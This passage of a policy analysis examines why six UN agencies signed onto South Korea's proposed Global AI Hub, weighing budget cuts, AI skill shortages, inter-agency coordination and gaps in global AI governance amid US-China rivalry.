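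This is weak evidence, since the Korean government chose which agencies to approach and may never have asked the others. But it does suggest that something besides lost income determined which agencies took part. A technical agency like the ITU has an obvious interest in AI regardless of its finances.

The timing supports the money explanation slightly more. By March 2026 the IOM, the ILO, the WHO and the WFP had all had a year of cuts, and Guterres had just warned of a financial collapse. An offer from a rich country would have been more welcome then than in 2023. However, the Korean plan dates from 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the cuts can explain only the agencies' response to it. If Korean officials are right that rival governments offered more, the cuts also do little to explain why the agencies chose South Korea.

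No known public statement by any of the six agencies cites its finances as a reason for joining the hub. The lack of one proves little by itself, because many of the agencies' announcements about job cuts date from 2025, before there was a letter to discuss, and few agency heads would want to say publicly that they had signed because they were short of cash. The WFP's budget presentation of September 2026 is more informative. Its managers told their board where new money might come from and what they would spend on AI and shared services, but did not mention the Korean hub.

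## Do the agencies lack people who know AI?

Korean officials claimed in Asia Business Daily that the UN agencies had no AI experts and so could not plan. Taken literally, this is untrue. In 2024 the WFP helped lead a UN-wide study of AI, published as the UN Chief Executives Board's (CEB) *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), and the UNDP was already giving its staff protected test environments for building AI tools. The officials may have meant that the agencies had too few engineers or no joint plan, both of which are more plausible.

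### What the six agencies were already doing

The ITU, the ILO and the WHO had done most of their AI work on standards, research and policy.

The ITU runs AI for Good, whose 2025 summit attracted more than 11,000 participants from at least 169 countries, according to a presentation by AI for Good. The platform also tracks more than 870 AI standards and technical documents in a shared database. The ITU can clearly find AI experts when it needs them, although these figures do not measure how many it employs. ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* reports that an ITU-led group has also tested AI in Fiji, Tonga and Vanuatu to locate people who lack a phone or internet connection and improve disaster warnings.

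The ILO studies how AI affects jobs and has an Observatory on AI and Work. One ILO study, which CEB summarised, concluded that generative AI would more often take over some of the tasks in a job than the whole job. It also estimated that automation could affect more than twice as large a share of women as of men. The ILO's training centre in Turin has built a chatbot called AnswerMate, which looks up relevant documents before replying.

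The WHO published guidance on the ethics of AI in health in 2021 and on large generative models in 2024. It also leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which uses automated text analysis to find early signs of outbreaks in news and other public reports. The CEB study is a poor guide to the WHO's engineering work because its lists of bodies consulted do not include the WHO.

The WFP, the UNDP and the IOM have concentrated more on tools for their own operations. The WFP had used machine learning for several years when it set up a task force on responsible AI in 2024. Its managers worried then that a formal AI strategy would go out of date too quickly, but the agency has since adopted one. One WFP project uses AI to estimate where people's diets contain too few vitamins and minerals. The agency's request for AI money in 2027 also shows that it could plan.

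By 2024, the UNDP had an AI working group of senior managers from its regional offices. Its staff could build a prototype in a test environment in about two weeks, then pass it to a longer software project. The agency had also developed a questionnaire to help governments judge whether they have the data, connections and skills to use AI. Robert Opp, its chief digital officer, now directs a Digital, AI and Innovation Hub inside the agency, according to ITU's *UNGIS High-Level meeting*.

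The IOM, which collects data on where displaced people are and what they need, has also used AI to seek funding. In October 2025 Michael Che Bugembe demonstrated three IOM programs to the Digital & Technology Network, a group of chief information officers from across the UN. One program compiled profiles of donors, another gathered data on climate and migration, and a third drafted funding proposals. A fourth program passed work between them. The system cut research from hours or days to minutes and made proposals more successful, according to CEB's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) Meeting Report* (2025). That assessment came from the IOM's own demonstration, but other agencies were interested enough to discuss adapting the system.

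Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* reports that many other UN agencies have set up AI teams in the last few years. Few agencies publish how many AI specialists they employ, so the usual measure is the number of projects. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) counted 729 projects, up from 406 a year earlier, with 53 UN bodies contributing. AI for Good later put the total at more than 785.

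Project counts are a weak measure of expertise. The CEB task force compiled its catalogue of 716 projects from surveys and lists that other UN groups had made at different times and by different methods. It removed duplicates but warned that the result was only a sample. The catalogue included reports, courses and meetings as well as working software, so an agency could add several entries without hiring an engineer.

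### The UNDP's hub in Rome

The UNDP also had experience running an AI hub with a host government. It leads the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome with Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy. The two launched it in 2025, after Italy's G7 presidency, and the G7 endorsed it.

The Rome hub brings companies from G7 countries together with African ones and has its own money to invest alongside them. DeepLeaf, a Moroccan start-up that advises farmers on crop health, opened its underlying AI model so other African developers could adapt it to their own crops. The Tunisian company NextAV, which uses AI to sharpen public satellite images, takes part in the hub's computing programme. The Italian grid company Terna is testing the sharpened images for planning and monitoring infrastructure.

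In August 2026 Park Soo-hyun, the governor of South Korea's Chungcheongnam-do Province, went to Rome to learn how the AI Hub there worked. He had asked for the visit and hoped to sign a formal partnership, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026). His visit does not fit well with the idea that UNDP, at least, depended on South Korea for AI plans.

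But the Rome hub has a different purpose from the one South Korea proposed. It helps companies and governments spread AI in Africa, and it has no evident role in supplying engineers to the ILO or the WHO. So the UNDP could have a successful hub in Rome and still want a platform that UN agencies share.

### How the UN already shares AI work

UN bodies have coordinated their AI policies since at least 2019, when the CEB endorsed a common approach to helping developing countries build AI skills. In October 2020 one of its committees created the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by the ITU and UNESCO. The group wrote common principles for the ethical use of AI and a paper on AI governance, according to CEB's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its mandate under the committee ended in October 2025. It is now a permanent body with more than 50 members, and the ITU and UNESCO still provide its secretariat,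 according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*.

For engineering, agencies can turn to the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which sells them shared technology services at cost. At the end of 2025 it had 687 personnel and 136 partners and clients, according to UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025* (2026). That headcount covers all its work, including cybersecurity and cloud hosting, not just AI engineering. About 46% of the personnel were consultants.

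UNICC opened its own AI hub in mid-2025. The hub advises agencies, builds AI tools for them and offers a secure place to test software. It has also started a training programme for UN staff, and UNICC has created a pool of AI specialists it can call on. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025) describes a "collaborative platform" with shared resources for the whole UN system, which is close to what South Korea would propose to the agencies in 2026.

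The UN now has several AI hubs with similar names and quite different jobs:

| Hub | Who runs it | Opened | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICC AI Hub | UNICC | Mid-2025 | Advice, shared tools, testing and training for UN bodies |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Italy and the UNDP | 2025 | Investment and partnerships for AI projects in Africa |
| UN AI Resource Hub | The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | December 2025 | A searchable list of UN AI projects |
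| Global AI Hub | South Korea and its partners, under terms still to be settled | Not open by October 2026 | Shared staff, computing and projects, as planned |

UN officials had also considered a joint AI platform before the Korean plan took shape. In January 2024, a CEB task force was told to find ways for agencies to pool their technical capacity, including by studying whether the UN could build its own generative AI platform. Ten months later, South Korea's Democratic Party set up the committee that developed its plan. The officials' statement that the UN had overlooked such a plan is therefore wrong, although the UN's version was much less definite.

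The task force's report recommended a shared place to host projects, with code, data and AI models that agencies could reuse. It also suggested looking for governments and companies that could provide computing, expertise and other in-kind help. This is some of the best evidence that UN agencies wanted what a host country could offer. But the report did not propose a new institution or specify where the help should come from.

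### What surveys found about skills

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), which reviews management across the UN, has not determined how serious the skills shortage is. For 2026 it planned work on digital transformation, shared services, recruitment and data governance, but no review specifically of AI skills (JIU, 2026). The unit's remit will not cover the IOM until January 2027.

Two consultants from Boston Consulting Group presented the closest thing to an audit, a survey and analysis of AI in 23 organisations, at the Digital & Technology Network's meeting in Valencia in May 2026. They found that the organisations were quickly increasing their spending on AI but had trouble moving from trials to wide use. Staff often knew too little about AI, and the organisations had too little technical expertise.

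The consultants found problems beyond a lack of skills, and did not think the main ones were technical. Many organisations had not decided who was responsible for AI systems or who would oversee them. Their existing procedures left little room for AI, and they had no good way to measure whether a tool was worth its cost. CEB's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) Session Report* (2026) summarises these findings without percentages or results for individual agencies, so readers cannot tell whether the ILO, say, was worse off than the WFP. Boston Consulting Group sells advice on reorganising institutions and may be inclined to see organisational problems, but its findings agree with those of an earlier survey by different people.

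Sabina Robayo of the UN Advisory Alliance presented that earlier work in October 2025. It drew on a survey and interviews with network members. Most organisations had fewer than five AI tools in use, though many more were in development. The biggest obstacles the organisations named were a lack of agreement between agencies and uncertainty about what a joint project should cover. Other main obstacles included unclear responsibility, tight budgets, technical complexity and incompatible data.

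Robayo also asked whether the UN needed a shared "agentic" AI tool, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps on its own. Only 22% of respondents rated the need as high, and nobody called it critical. About 70% said it was moderate, low or non-existent. These answers suggest that agencies were not desperate for a joint platform five months before they signed the Korean letter. But support rose in a live poll during the meeting, after members had watched demonstrations of other agencies' tools. A shared tool is also only one thing a hub could provide.

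### Four shortages that are easy to confuse

An agency can lack people who understand AI policy, engineers who can build AI systems, computing power and data, or an arrangement for working with other agencies. The claim that the agencies had "no AI experts" does not distinguish between these shortages, and a Korean hub would help with some more than others.

There is little evidence that the agencies seriously lack policy specialists. The ILO, the WHO and the ITU were producing research, guidance or standards before they turned to South Korea, and the working group had written ethical principles for the whole UN. Individual agencies may well want more specialists, especially after the job cuts of 2025 and 2026, but the agencies evidently had some people who could write a plan.

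There is better evidence of a shortage of engineers. Boston Consulting Group reported a lack of technical expertise, and most organisations in Robayo's survey were running only a few tools. The UN refugee agency, which joined the Seoul declaration on the hub in May 2026, had tested about 30 generative AI ideas by 2024 and put eight into regular use. Some of the others may have been bad ideas, though, and the agency also stresses data and governance in its own account.

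A useful tool does not always need many engineers. With a small team, the UN Secretariat took about two months to build the core of a chatbot for searching official documents, and then spent more time testing it. For tools like this, which send questions to a commercial AI model, a few good engineers could make a large difference to an agency that has none to spare.

Computing power seems to be a smaller problem for now, because agencies can rent it from companies such as Microsoft. UNICC has also offered a private cloud for sensitive data since January 2025. UNICC and Luxembourg signed a partnership in July 2024, but they were still exploring access to Luxembourg's supercomputers, according to UNICC's report on 2024 and 2025. Agencies would need far more computing power to train a large model themselves. The CEB task force raised the possibility of a UN model for languages and cultures that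 commercial models serve badly, but only as a subject for further study.

Data is a more immediate problem. The technology chiefs who met in Valencia agreed that poor data quality, inconsistent labels and limited access were major constraints on AI. An engineer in Korea could help clean up a dataset, but someone at the agency would first have to explain what the records meant and decide who could see them.

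The evidence is strongest for coordination. Robayo found that agencies were duplicating some of each other's AI work. The cause could be the rivalry that Korean officials described, or agencies may not have known about each other's projects. They can cooperate when they want to. Thirteen UN agencies contributed to UNifyHR, a chatbot that has answered questions about personnel rules since October 2024.

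Paying for shared work is harder. In October 2025 a UN platform for sharing open-source software needed at least ten organisations to support it, and only two had finalised agreements. By May 2026, members were discussing contributions of $10,000 a year each. UN agencies can afford that amount, so the difficulty was probably getting each one to pay for something all of them could use. A host government that paid the common costs would solve this problem even if it supplied no new AI experts.

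### What the two-stage Korean plan would change

The first stage of the Korean plan is a joint platform with specialist staff. It could ease the shortage of engineers if South Korea paid for new ones, and it could improve coordination if agencies built tools together. It could also provide computing and shared data storage.

According to the surveys, much of the difficulty comes in the second stage, when each agency applies AI to its own work. An agency has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. The hub could send engineers or offer courses, and The Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* reports that the hub would train AI professionals. But people inside the agency would have to do most of the work.

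Food logistics gives an idea of how the stages would fit together. Suppose that a drought is driving families from their homes, and the WFP has to decide how much food to send to one district. (The numbers here are invented, and nobody has assigned this task to the hub.)

1. Hub staff combine the IOM's counts of displaced people, the WFP's household surveys and the WHO's reports on malnutrition. They match the place names and dates, which the three agencies may record differently.
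2. Engineers train a model on past droughts to forecast how many people will need food in four weeks. They test it on droughts that they left out of the training data.
3. The model forecasts that 60,000 people will need food. At half a kilogram per person per day, the WFP would need 30 tonnes a day, or 900 tonnes for 30 days.
4. A WFP logistics officer compares the forecast with reports from the district, decides whether to trust it and arranges the trucks. If only 48,000 people turn out to need food, the WFP will have sent 180 tonnes too much.
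5. The IOM uses the same forecast to plan shelter, without having to build a model of its own.

The joint platform handles the first two steps, and the agencies handle the other three. In this case the WFP would gain less from extra engineers than from the other agencies' data, since it already has AI experience and supply-chain planning tools. An agency with fewer engineers would gain more from the extra engineers. The hub could therefore relieve a different shortage at each of the six agencies.

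The hub would also need the agencies to hand over sensitive information. The IOM's records might reveal where vulnerable people were living, so the agency would want to know who could read them on a platform in South Korea and whether a Korean court could demand them. A headquarters agreement could settle the legal question, but the agencies would still have to trust the people running the system.

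At the Valencia meeting, which ended eight days before the declaration in Seoul, the UN's technology chiefs called for closer scrutiny of proposals for AI hubs. They noted that a hub with outside support could affect an agency's long-term control of its data and technology. They proposed a small group to write common criteria for judging such offers, including how an agency could move its data and systems elsewhere if it wanted to leave. The published summary of their discussion names no particular hub.

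The Korean plan had not yet faced that test. When South Korea and its partners met in May, they still had to write a phased plan for the hub through working groups, according to Digital Today. In October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told senior officials from about 50 countries that the hub would launch soon (박, 2026, *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*, ZDNet Korea).

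## Is there a gap in global AI governance that the hub could fill?

Park Tae-woong also attributed the agencies' interest to the rivalry between the United States and China. The two countries have most of the world's AI computing power and disagree about how to govern the technology, so no international body can set rules that both will accept. On this view, a third country such as South Korea could host work that neither power would let the other lead.

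The disagreement is real, but the UN already had bodies for discussing AI rules when the agencies signed the Korean letter. Those bodies were weak because governments had given them little power, and a new institution in South Korea would have the same problem. The hub could more plausibly help poorer countries take part in AI governance, a smaller task that governments say they care about.

### What the UN had already set up

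The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) defines what each can do, and neither may deal with military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals rather than government representatives. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports should be useful to policymakers but may not prescribe policy, and the resolution gives them no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

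The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and planned its first comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). That concentration helps to explain why so many governments feel left out. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

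The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI governance. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It produced a summary by its two co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), sets out four points on which the co-chairs saw governments and other participants converging. A government could agree with all four without changing anything it does: AI could help development if countries built their own capacity; gaps in computing and skills persisted; AI developers and users had to protect human rights and children; and no single government or company could govern AI alone.

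The second Dialogue will be harder to run because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the technology agreement that member states adopted in 2024. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed as co-chairs Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN (not Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who promoted the hub), and Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. They will hold the meeting on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). South Korea will therefore co-lead a UN negotiation on AI governance in New York, whether or not the hub has opened.

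The Dialogue may not last. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that the General Assembly had authorised only one more session. Governments may decide during the Compact review whether to continue the Dialogue. If they let it lapse, the case for another forum would be stronger than it was in 2026, but the same governments would presumably have little interest in replacing it.

The ITU's standards work is narrower and more technical. Its members write specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together, and one of its study groups has been working on ways to benchmark AI. The ITU's AI Standards Exchange connects ITU standards with those of other bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies can ignore an ITU technical standard unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

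In July 2026 the ITU also launched a commission of about 44 people, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission's stated priority was to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, and it has no regulatory powers. The ITU also belonged to the joint secretariat for the Geneva Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026), so it had little need for a Korean hub to take part in AI governance.

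A lack of money may explain the agencies' motives better than the supposed lack of a forum. The General Assembly resolution encourages UN agencies to help countries build AI skills, but "within their respective mandates and resources". Governments had given the agencies more to do on AI without giving them money to do it. A host country that offered to pay for training would have been useful to them, so this part of the governance explanation overlaps with the explanation about budgets.

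### What Washington and Beijing want

The US government objects to UN control of AI in general, not just to particular proposals. In a 2025 debate on military AI, it called efforts to control the technology through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". In another statement, on a military AI resolution, it said that trying to determine AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". It was also the only country to push back when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

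The United States offers an alternative. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a summit in India in February 2026 that countries should reject global governance of AI and build on American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the accompanying US offers of technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, a new fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI, and export packages that could include a partner country's own AI companies. Kratsios, like the UN, warned that developing countries were falling behind, but he wanted them to catch up as customers and partners of American companies.

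The State Department took the same position in June at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Jacob Helberg, a senior department official, told governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US and 34 other countries signed a statement backing a pro-growth approach.

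China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, a position a Chinese official repeated in China Daily (2026) in June. It has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote AI cooperation and global AI governance.

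Xinhua reported that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. That resembles much of what South Korea proposed for its hub, except that governments join WAICO while UN agencies would share the hub.

WAICO's importance is hard to judge. Experts at the Brookings meeting thought it offered more show than firm commitments and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They were too dismissive about Africa, since ten of the original 29 signatories were African, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). António Guterres went to Shanghai for the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to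 Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and had reason to choose his warmest remarks, but his presence suggests the UN didn't want to treat WAICO as a rival.

The United States and China set out their positions at the Geneva Dialogue, a week before WAICO's launch. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, TNW reported. China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Washington sent a White House adviser instead of a minister.

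Park's argument does apply to the practical side of this contest. A UN agency that wants help with AI might not want to depend on American exports or work through a Chinese-led organisation, and South Korea is a third option, though it is an American ally. But the agency would only be choosing a supplier of training and technology, and the deadlock over rules would remain whichever supplier it chose.

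### What the ITU decided in Doha

ITU member states fought over AI at their Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, Qatar, which ended on 27 November 2026. The conference meets every four years and is the ITU's highest decision-making body. It tested how much AI governance governments would allow the ITU, one of the hub's partners, to do.

The argument centred on Resolution 214, which guides the ITU's work on AI. Before the conference, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the text. It also wanted to remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The change to "super intelligence" would presumably have moved the resolution away from AI systems that people already use.

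Kim Eun-ju, the former ITU official, wrote during the conference that China, India, Vietnam and Australia had also proposed amendments. Australia wanted more transparency, firmer finances and closer supervision for AI for Good. The American representative opposed giving the ITU a larger role in regulating or controlling AI. Kim thought the main decision was whether the ITU should stick to telecommunications standards and training for developing countries, or move into AI policy in general. She warned that a wider role could duplicate the work of other UN bodies and leave nobody clearly responsible, but she thought the ITU should not neglect the gap between rich and poor countries.

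The priorities that governments announced at the end are close to the narrower version. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments agreed to promote secure AI systems that work together, support international AI standards for communications technology, and help developing countries build skills. The AI priorities do not mention regulation or ethics.

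The United States may not have got its prohibition. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the conference's Final Acts, but the ITU restricted the provisional text to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The public announcement is equally consistent with a ban on governance work and with a resolution that hardly changed. Gibson reports that governments reached consensus on the priorities, so both powers could probably accept standards and training.

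South Korea's representative presented the Global AI Hub at the same conference. How ITU members receive the hub will depend partly on whether they hear it described as a training centre or as a place to write AI rules. A training centre fits what they announced in Doha. If South Korea presented it as a place to write rules, the United States would have an obvious reason to object to ITU staff working there, and the ITU couldn't avoid that objection by doing the work in another country.

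### Institutions, binding rules or participation?

Of the possible gaps in global AI governance, a shortage of institutions is the least convincing. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and described them as fragmented and largely voluntary, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The G7 has its own reporting system for AI developers, and the European Union has an AI law. One expert at the Brookings meeting thought the UN could be most useful by coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new ones. Participants in Geneva had already proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect these efforts, supported by a UN partnerships hub, and Chatham House wanted ODET to lead that work. A Korean hub that tried to coordinate AI governance would be competing with groups already trying to do so.

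The shortage of binding rules is much clearer. The EU's AI Act is binding within the EU, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but neither binds the American and Chinese governments. Some leaders want a global treaty. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. Such a treaty would have little effect without the two leading AI powers, and the US rejects the idea. South Korea could host talks between them, but the lack of a venue has not been the obstacle. In July 2026 Washington and Beijing were preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump, so they could also negotiate without a host from the UN system.

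The third possibility is that the rules and forums exist but poorer countries can't make much use of them. Governments seem to share this view. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Governments that want computing and engineers have an interest in ranking capacity-building first. But the panel also concluded that the divide comes from countries' differing ability to influence how AI develops, as well as their access to it.

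A government can speak at the Global Dialogue and still have little useful to contribute. For example, a health ministry might send a delegate to a meeting on tests for medical chatbots. If nobody at the ministry has tried the chatbots in the country's own languages, the delegate can support or oppose other people's drafts but can't show where the tests would fail. A hub could help by supplying engineers, computing time and training.

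Participation also affects what rules countries will accept. At the General Assembly, Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that pacing could become "a new form of gatekeeping". A government that cannot check safety claims itself is more likely to suspect richer countries of using safety as an excuse to keep their lead.

This is the best form of the governance explanation, but it requires changing whom the hub serves. In March 2026, the prime minister's office described the hub as a platform for UN agencies. Countries that lack engineers and computing would benefit only indirectly, through better projects, unless the hub also opened its training and computing to their officials. President Lee Jae-myung moved closer to that idea in September, when he told the General Assembly that the hub should ensure no country or individual missed out on AI's basic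 benefits. He stated only an aim, and the terms of access still have to be negotiated.

### Could six agencies make AI rules?

Most of the hub's proposed programme is applied work, as Breeze in Busan expected. But the IOM also lists governance, standards and safety among the hub's functions, and Prime Minister Kim Min-seok mentioned rules to the Swiss president. "Governance" could mean training officials, writing guidance for agencies or setting rules for countries, and the agencies have very different powers to set rules for countries.

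| Agency | Can its members adopt rules that bind countries? | How the agency could affect AI |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Yes, through conventions that bind the countries that ratify them | Rules on software that hires, manages or monitors workers |
| ITU | Yes for radio frequencies, but its technical standards are voluntary | Standards and tests for AI in communications |
| WHO | Yes, through treaties and health regulations | Guidance on medical AI, with binding rules possible in principle |
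| IOM | No | Practices for handling migrants' data |
| UNDP | No | Advice to governments that are writing their own laws |
| WFP | No | Conditions for the systems it buys and the data it collects |

Even at the ILO, the ITU and the WHO, the power to make binding rules belongs to member states meeting under the agency's constitution, so the officials who signed the Korean letter could not give that power to a hub. In 2025, ILO members began negotiating a convention on digital platform work, and the draft covered automated systems that manage workers. The negotiations took place at the annual labour conference in Geneva, where governments, employers and unions all have votes. A hub could still supply research for such negotiations.

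The WFP, the UNDP and the IOM have even less reason to see the hub as a place to make rules for countries, because they cannot make such rules themselves. If a governance gap attracted them, it was probably the practical problem of using AI responsibly in their own work.

### How shared practice could become a standard

Supporters of the hub can reasonably answer that an institution can influence rules without the authority to make them, if enough people copy what it does. In 2001, for example, the WHO began checking the quality of medicines for HIV, and later for tuberculosis and malaria, mainly so that UN agencies would know which ones to buy. Regulators in many poorer countries now use those checks when deciding whether to approve a medicine. The WHO has no power to license drugs in those countries, but its work saves their regulators from repeating expensive assessments.

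The hub could try something similar with AI. The six agencies might agree on one set of questions for companies that want to sell them AI systems, covering how a system performs in less common languages, where it stores data and what the company will do after a serious error. A company would prepare its answers once for all six. A health or labour ministry working with one of the agencies could then use the same questions for its own purchases. If enough ministries did so, the ITU could turn the common parts into a formal standard, which governments could cite in law.

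Chatham House describes how small coalitions could create standards in roughly this way: governments, researchers and companies would agree on practical measures for a shared problem, such as detecting deepfakes, and others could adopt them later. At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would start with shared terms, comparable risk categories, multilingual tests and common ways to report incidents. They could keep different laws, but a developer wouldn't have to repeat every test in each country. The hub's engineers could try these ideas on real projects, which most diplomatic forums can't do.

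One weakness in the argument is that UN agencies buy a tiny share of the world's AI, so a large company could decline to answer their questions and lose very little. Buyers of HIV medicines for poor countries had more influence because donors paid for much of that market and could insist on approved products. A hub would have more influence over small suppliers, or over products made specifically for aid work and public health, than over the companies that build the most powerful models.

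The hub would also face competition from the United States and China. The American standards agency, NIST, has started work on standards for AI agents, while a Chinese government research academy used the ITU's July summit to launch an international effort on testing AI models. Experts at the Brookings meeting thought the two countries might split over standards for agents. The hub's methods could then become a third set that agencies have to reconcile with the other two. That would be less likely if the hub tested existing standards in practice and reported the results to the ITU and other standards bodies, instead of developing its own from scratch.

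The agencies would also have to follow the same practice themselves before anyone else could copy it, and they have often struggled to agree on joint AI work. When they do agree, they can write common standards through their existing networks without a hub, as their technology chiefs proposed to do in Valencia.

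## Why South Korea and not another country?

The agencies ended up talking to South Korea mainly because South Korea approached them, after a small group of politicians and academics had worked on the idea for more than a year. A shortage of money or engineers alone wouldn't explain the choice, since it could have led the agencies to any rich country that offered help. Korean officials also say the country beat six other governments to the hub, but nobody outside Korea is known to have confirmed this, and parts of their account are hard to believe.

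### How the campaign began

The plan dates to 2024, according to officials who spoke to Asia Business Daily. Lee Jae-myung, who is now president but then led the Democratic Party, told lawmaker Cha Ji-ho to develop an AI strategy. That November the party set up a Future Governance Committee, where Cha and Kim Woo-chang, then a professor at the Korean science and technology university KAIST, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. Within weeks President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and Cha reportedly attended rallies for Yoon's impeachment during the day and worked on the AI strategy at night.

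The Democratic Party was in opposition in 2024, although the newspaper calls it the ruling party. Cha and Kim were writing a policy paper and could not offer the UN a building or public money until Lee won the presidency in June 2025.

The officials say the project gained momentum from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, held in the Korean city of Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November 2025. APEC has 21 members, including the United States and China. Asia Business Daily reported that the leaders' joint declaration provided for an Asia-Pacific AI Center in Korea, which would be the country's first international AI body. An APEC official told the newspaper that some members had opposed the centre, and that Oh Hyun-joo of South Korea's National Security Office had worked through the night to get agreement.

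The leaders' text on AI, the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)* (APEC, 2025), is more guarded. The leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision" to set up a centre that Korea will fund and run by itself, and in the same sentence acknowledge similar efforts by other members. Governments that dislike a new body will often accept wording that only takes note of it, so this wording may have come out of the all-night talks. It makes the centre a Korean institution rather than an APEC one. The newspaper's account of the AI hub deserves the same caution, since much less of the evidence for it is public.

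After Gyeongju, Kim Woo-chang suggested that South Korea try to gather the AI functions of all international organisations, not just APEC's. He and Cha became coordinators of the prime minister's task force. Cha approached senior UN officials he knew from his time as a professor at the University of Manchester and with the medical charity Doctors Without Borders. The foreign ministry arranged other meetings. When talks ran late into the night, Kim went over the strategy with the president's office at dawn.

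The UN part of the campaign seems to have developed quickly. In February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry issued an AI action plan with 99 tasks. Its summary includes a special zone for an Asia-Pacific AI hub and a Korean AI agenda to promote at the UN, but doesn't mention a hub for UN agencies. Six agencies signed the letter of intent the following month. Korean officials presented this speed as an achievement, because negotiations with the UN usually take several years just to review the articles of an agreement. That timeline applies to binding agreements, however, and the letter was not binding.

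### Did the agencies turn to Korea?

The agencies "turned to" South Korea only in the sense that they agreed when it approached them. None of the March reports describes an agency asking Seoul for help, and according to Diplomacy Beyond, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok was still explaining the hosting plan to the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO shortly before the ceremony.

Because South Korea's prime minister brought the offer to the agencies, they needed only mild interest to discuss it, whereas searching the world for a host would have taken a pressing problem. The UN's AI task force had suggested in 2024 that agencies look for governments able to supply computing and expertise, so some of the six may have welcomed the offer. But that advice was addressed to the whole UN system, and no known document shows that any of the six acted on it in dealing with South Korea.

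This also partly explains why the agencies did not choose another country. An agency that never ran a search had no particular reason to compare South Korea with Canada or Germany. It had a Korean plan and had to decide whether to take the next step.

### The seven-country contest

Korean officials gave a more dramatic account on 27 May 2026, telling Asia Business Daily that seven countries had competed for the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. The newspaper wrote of "astronomical" offers, and a senior official said that other countries had promised far more than Korea. The officials said South Korea was also at a disadvantage because UN employees from the United States and Europe preferred to work in Western countries.

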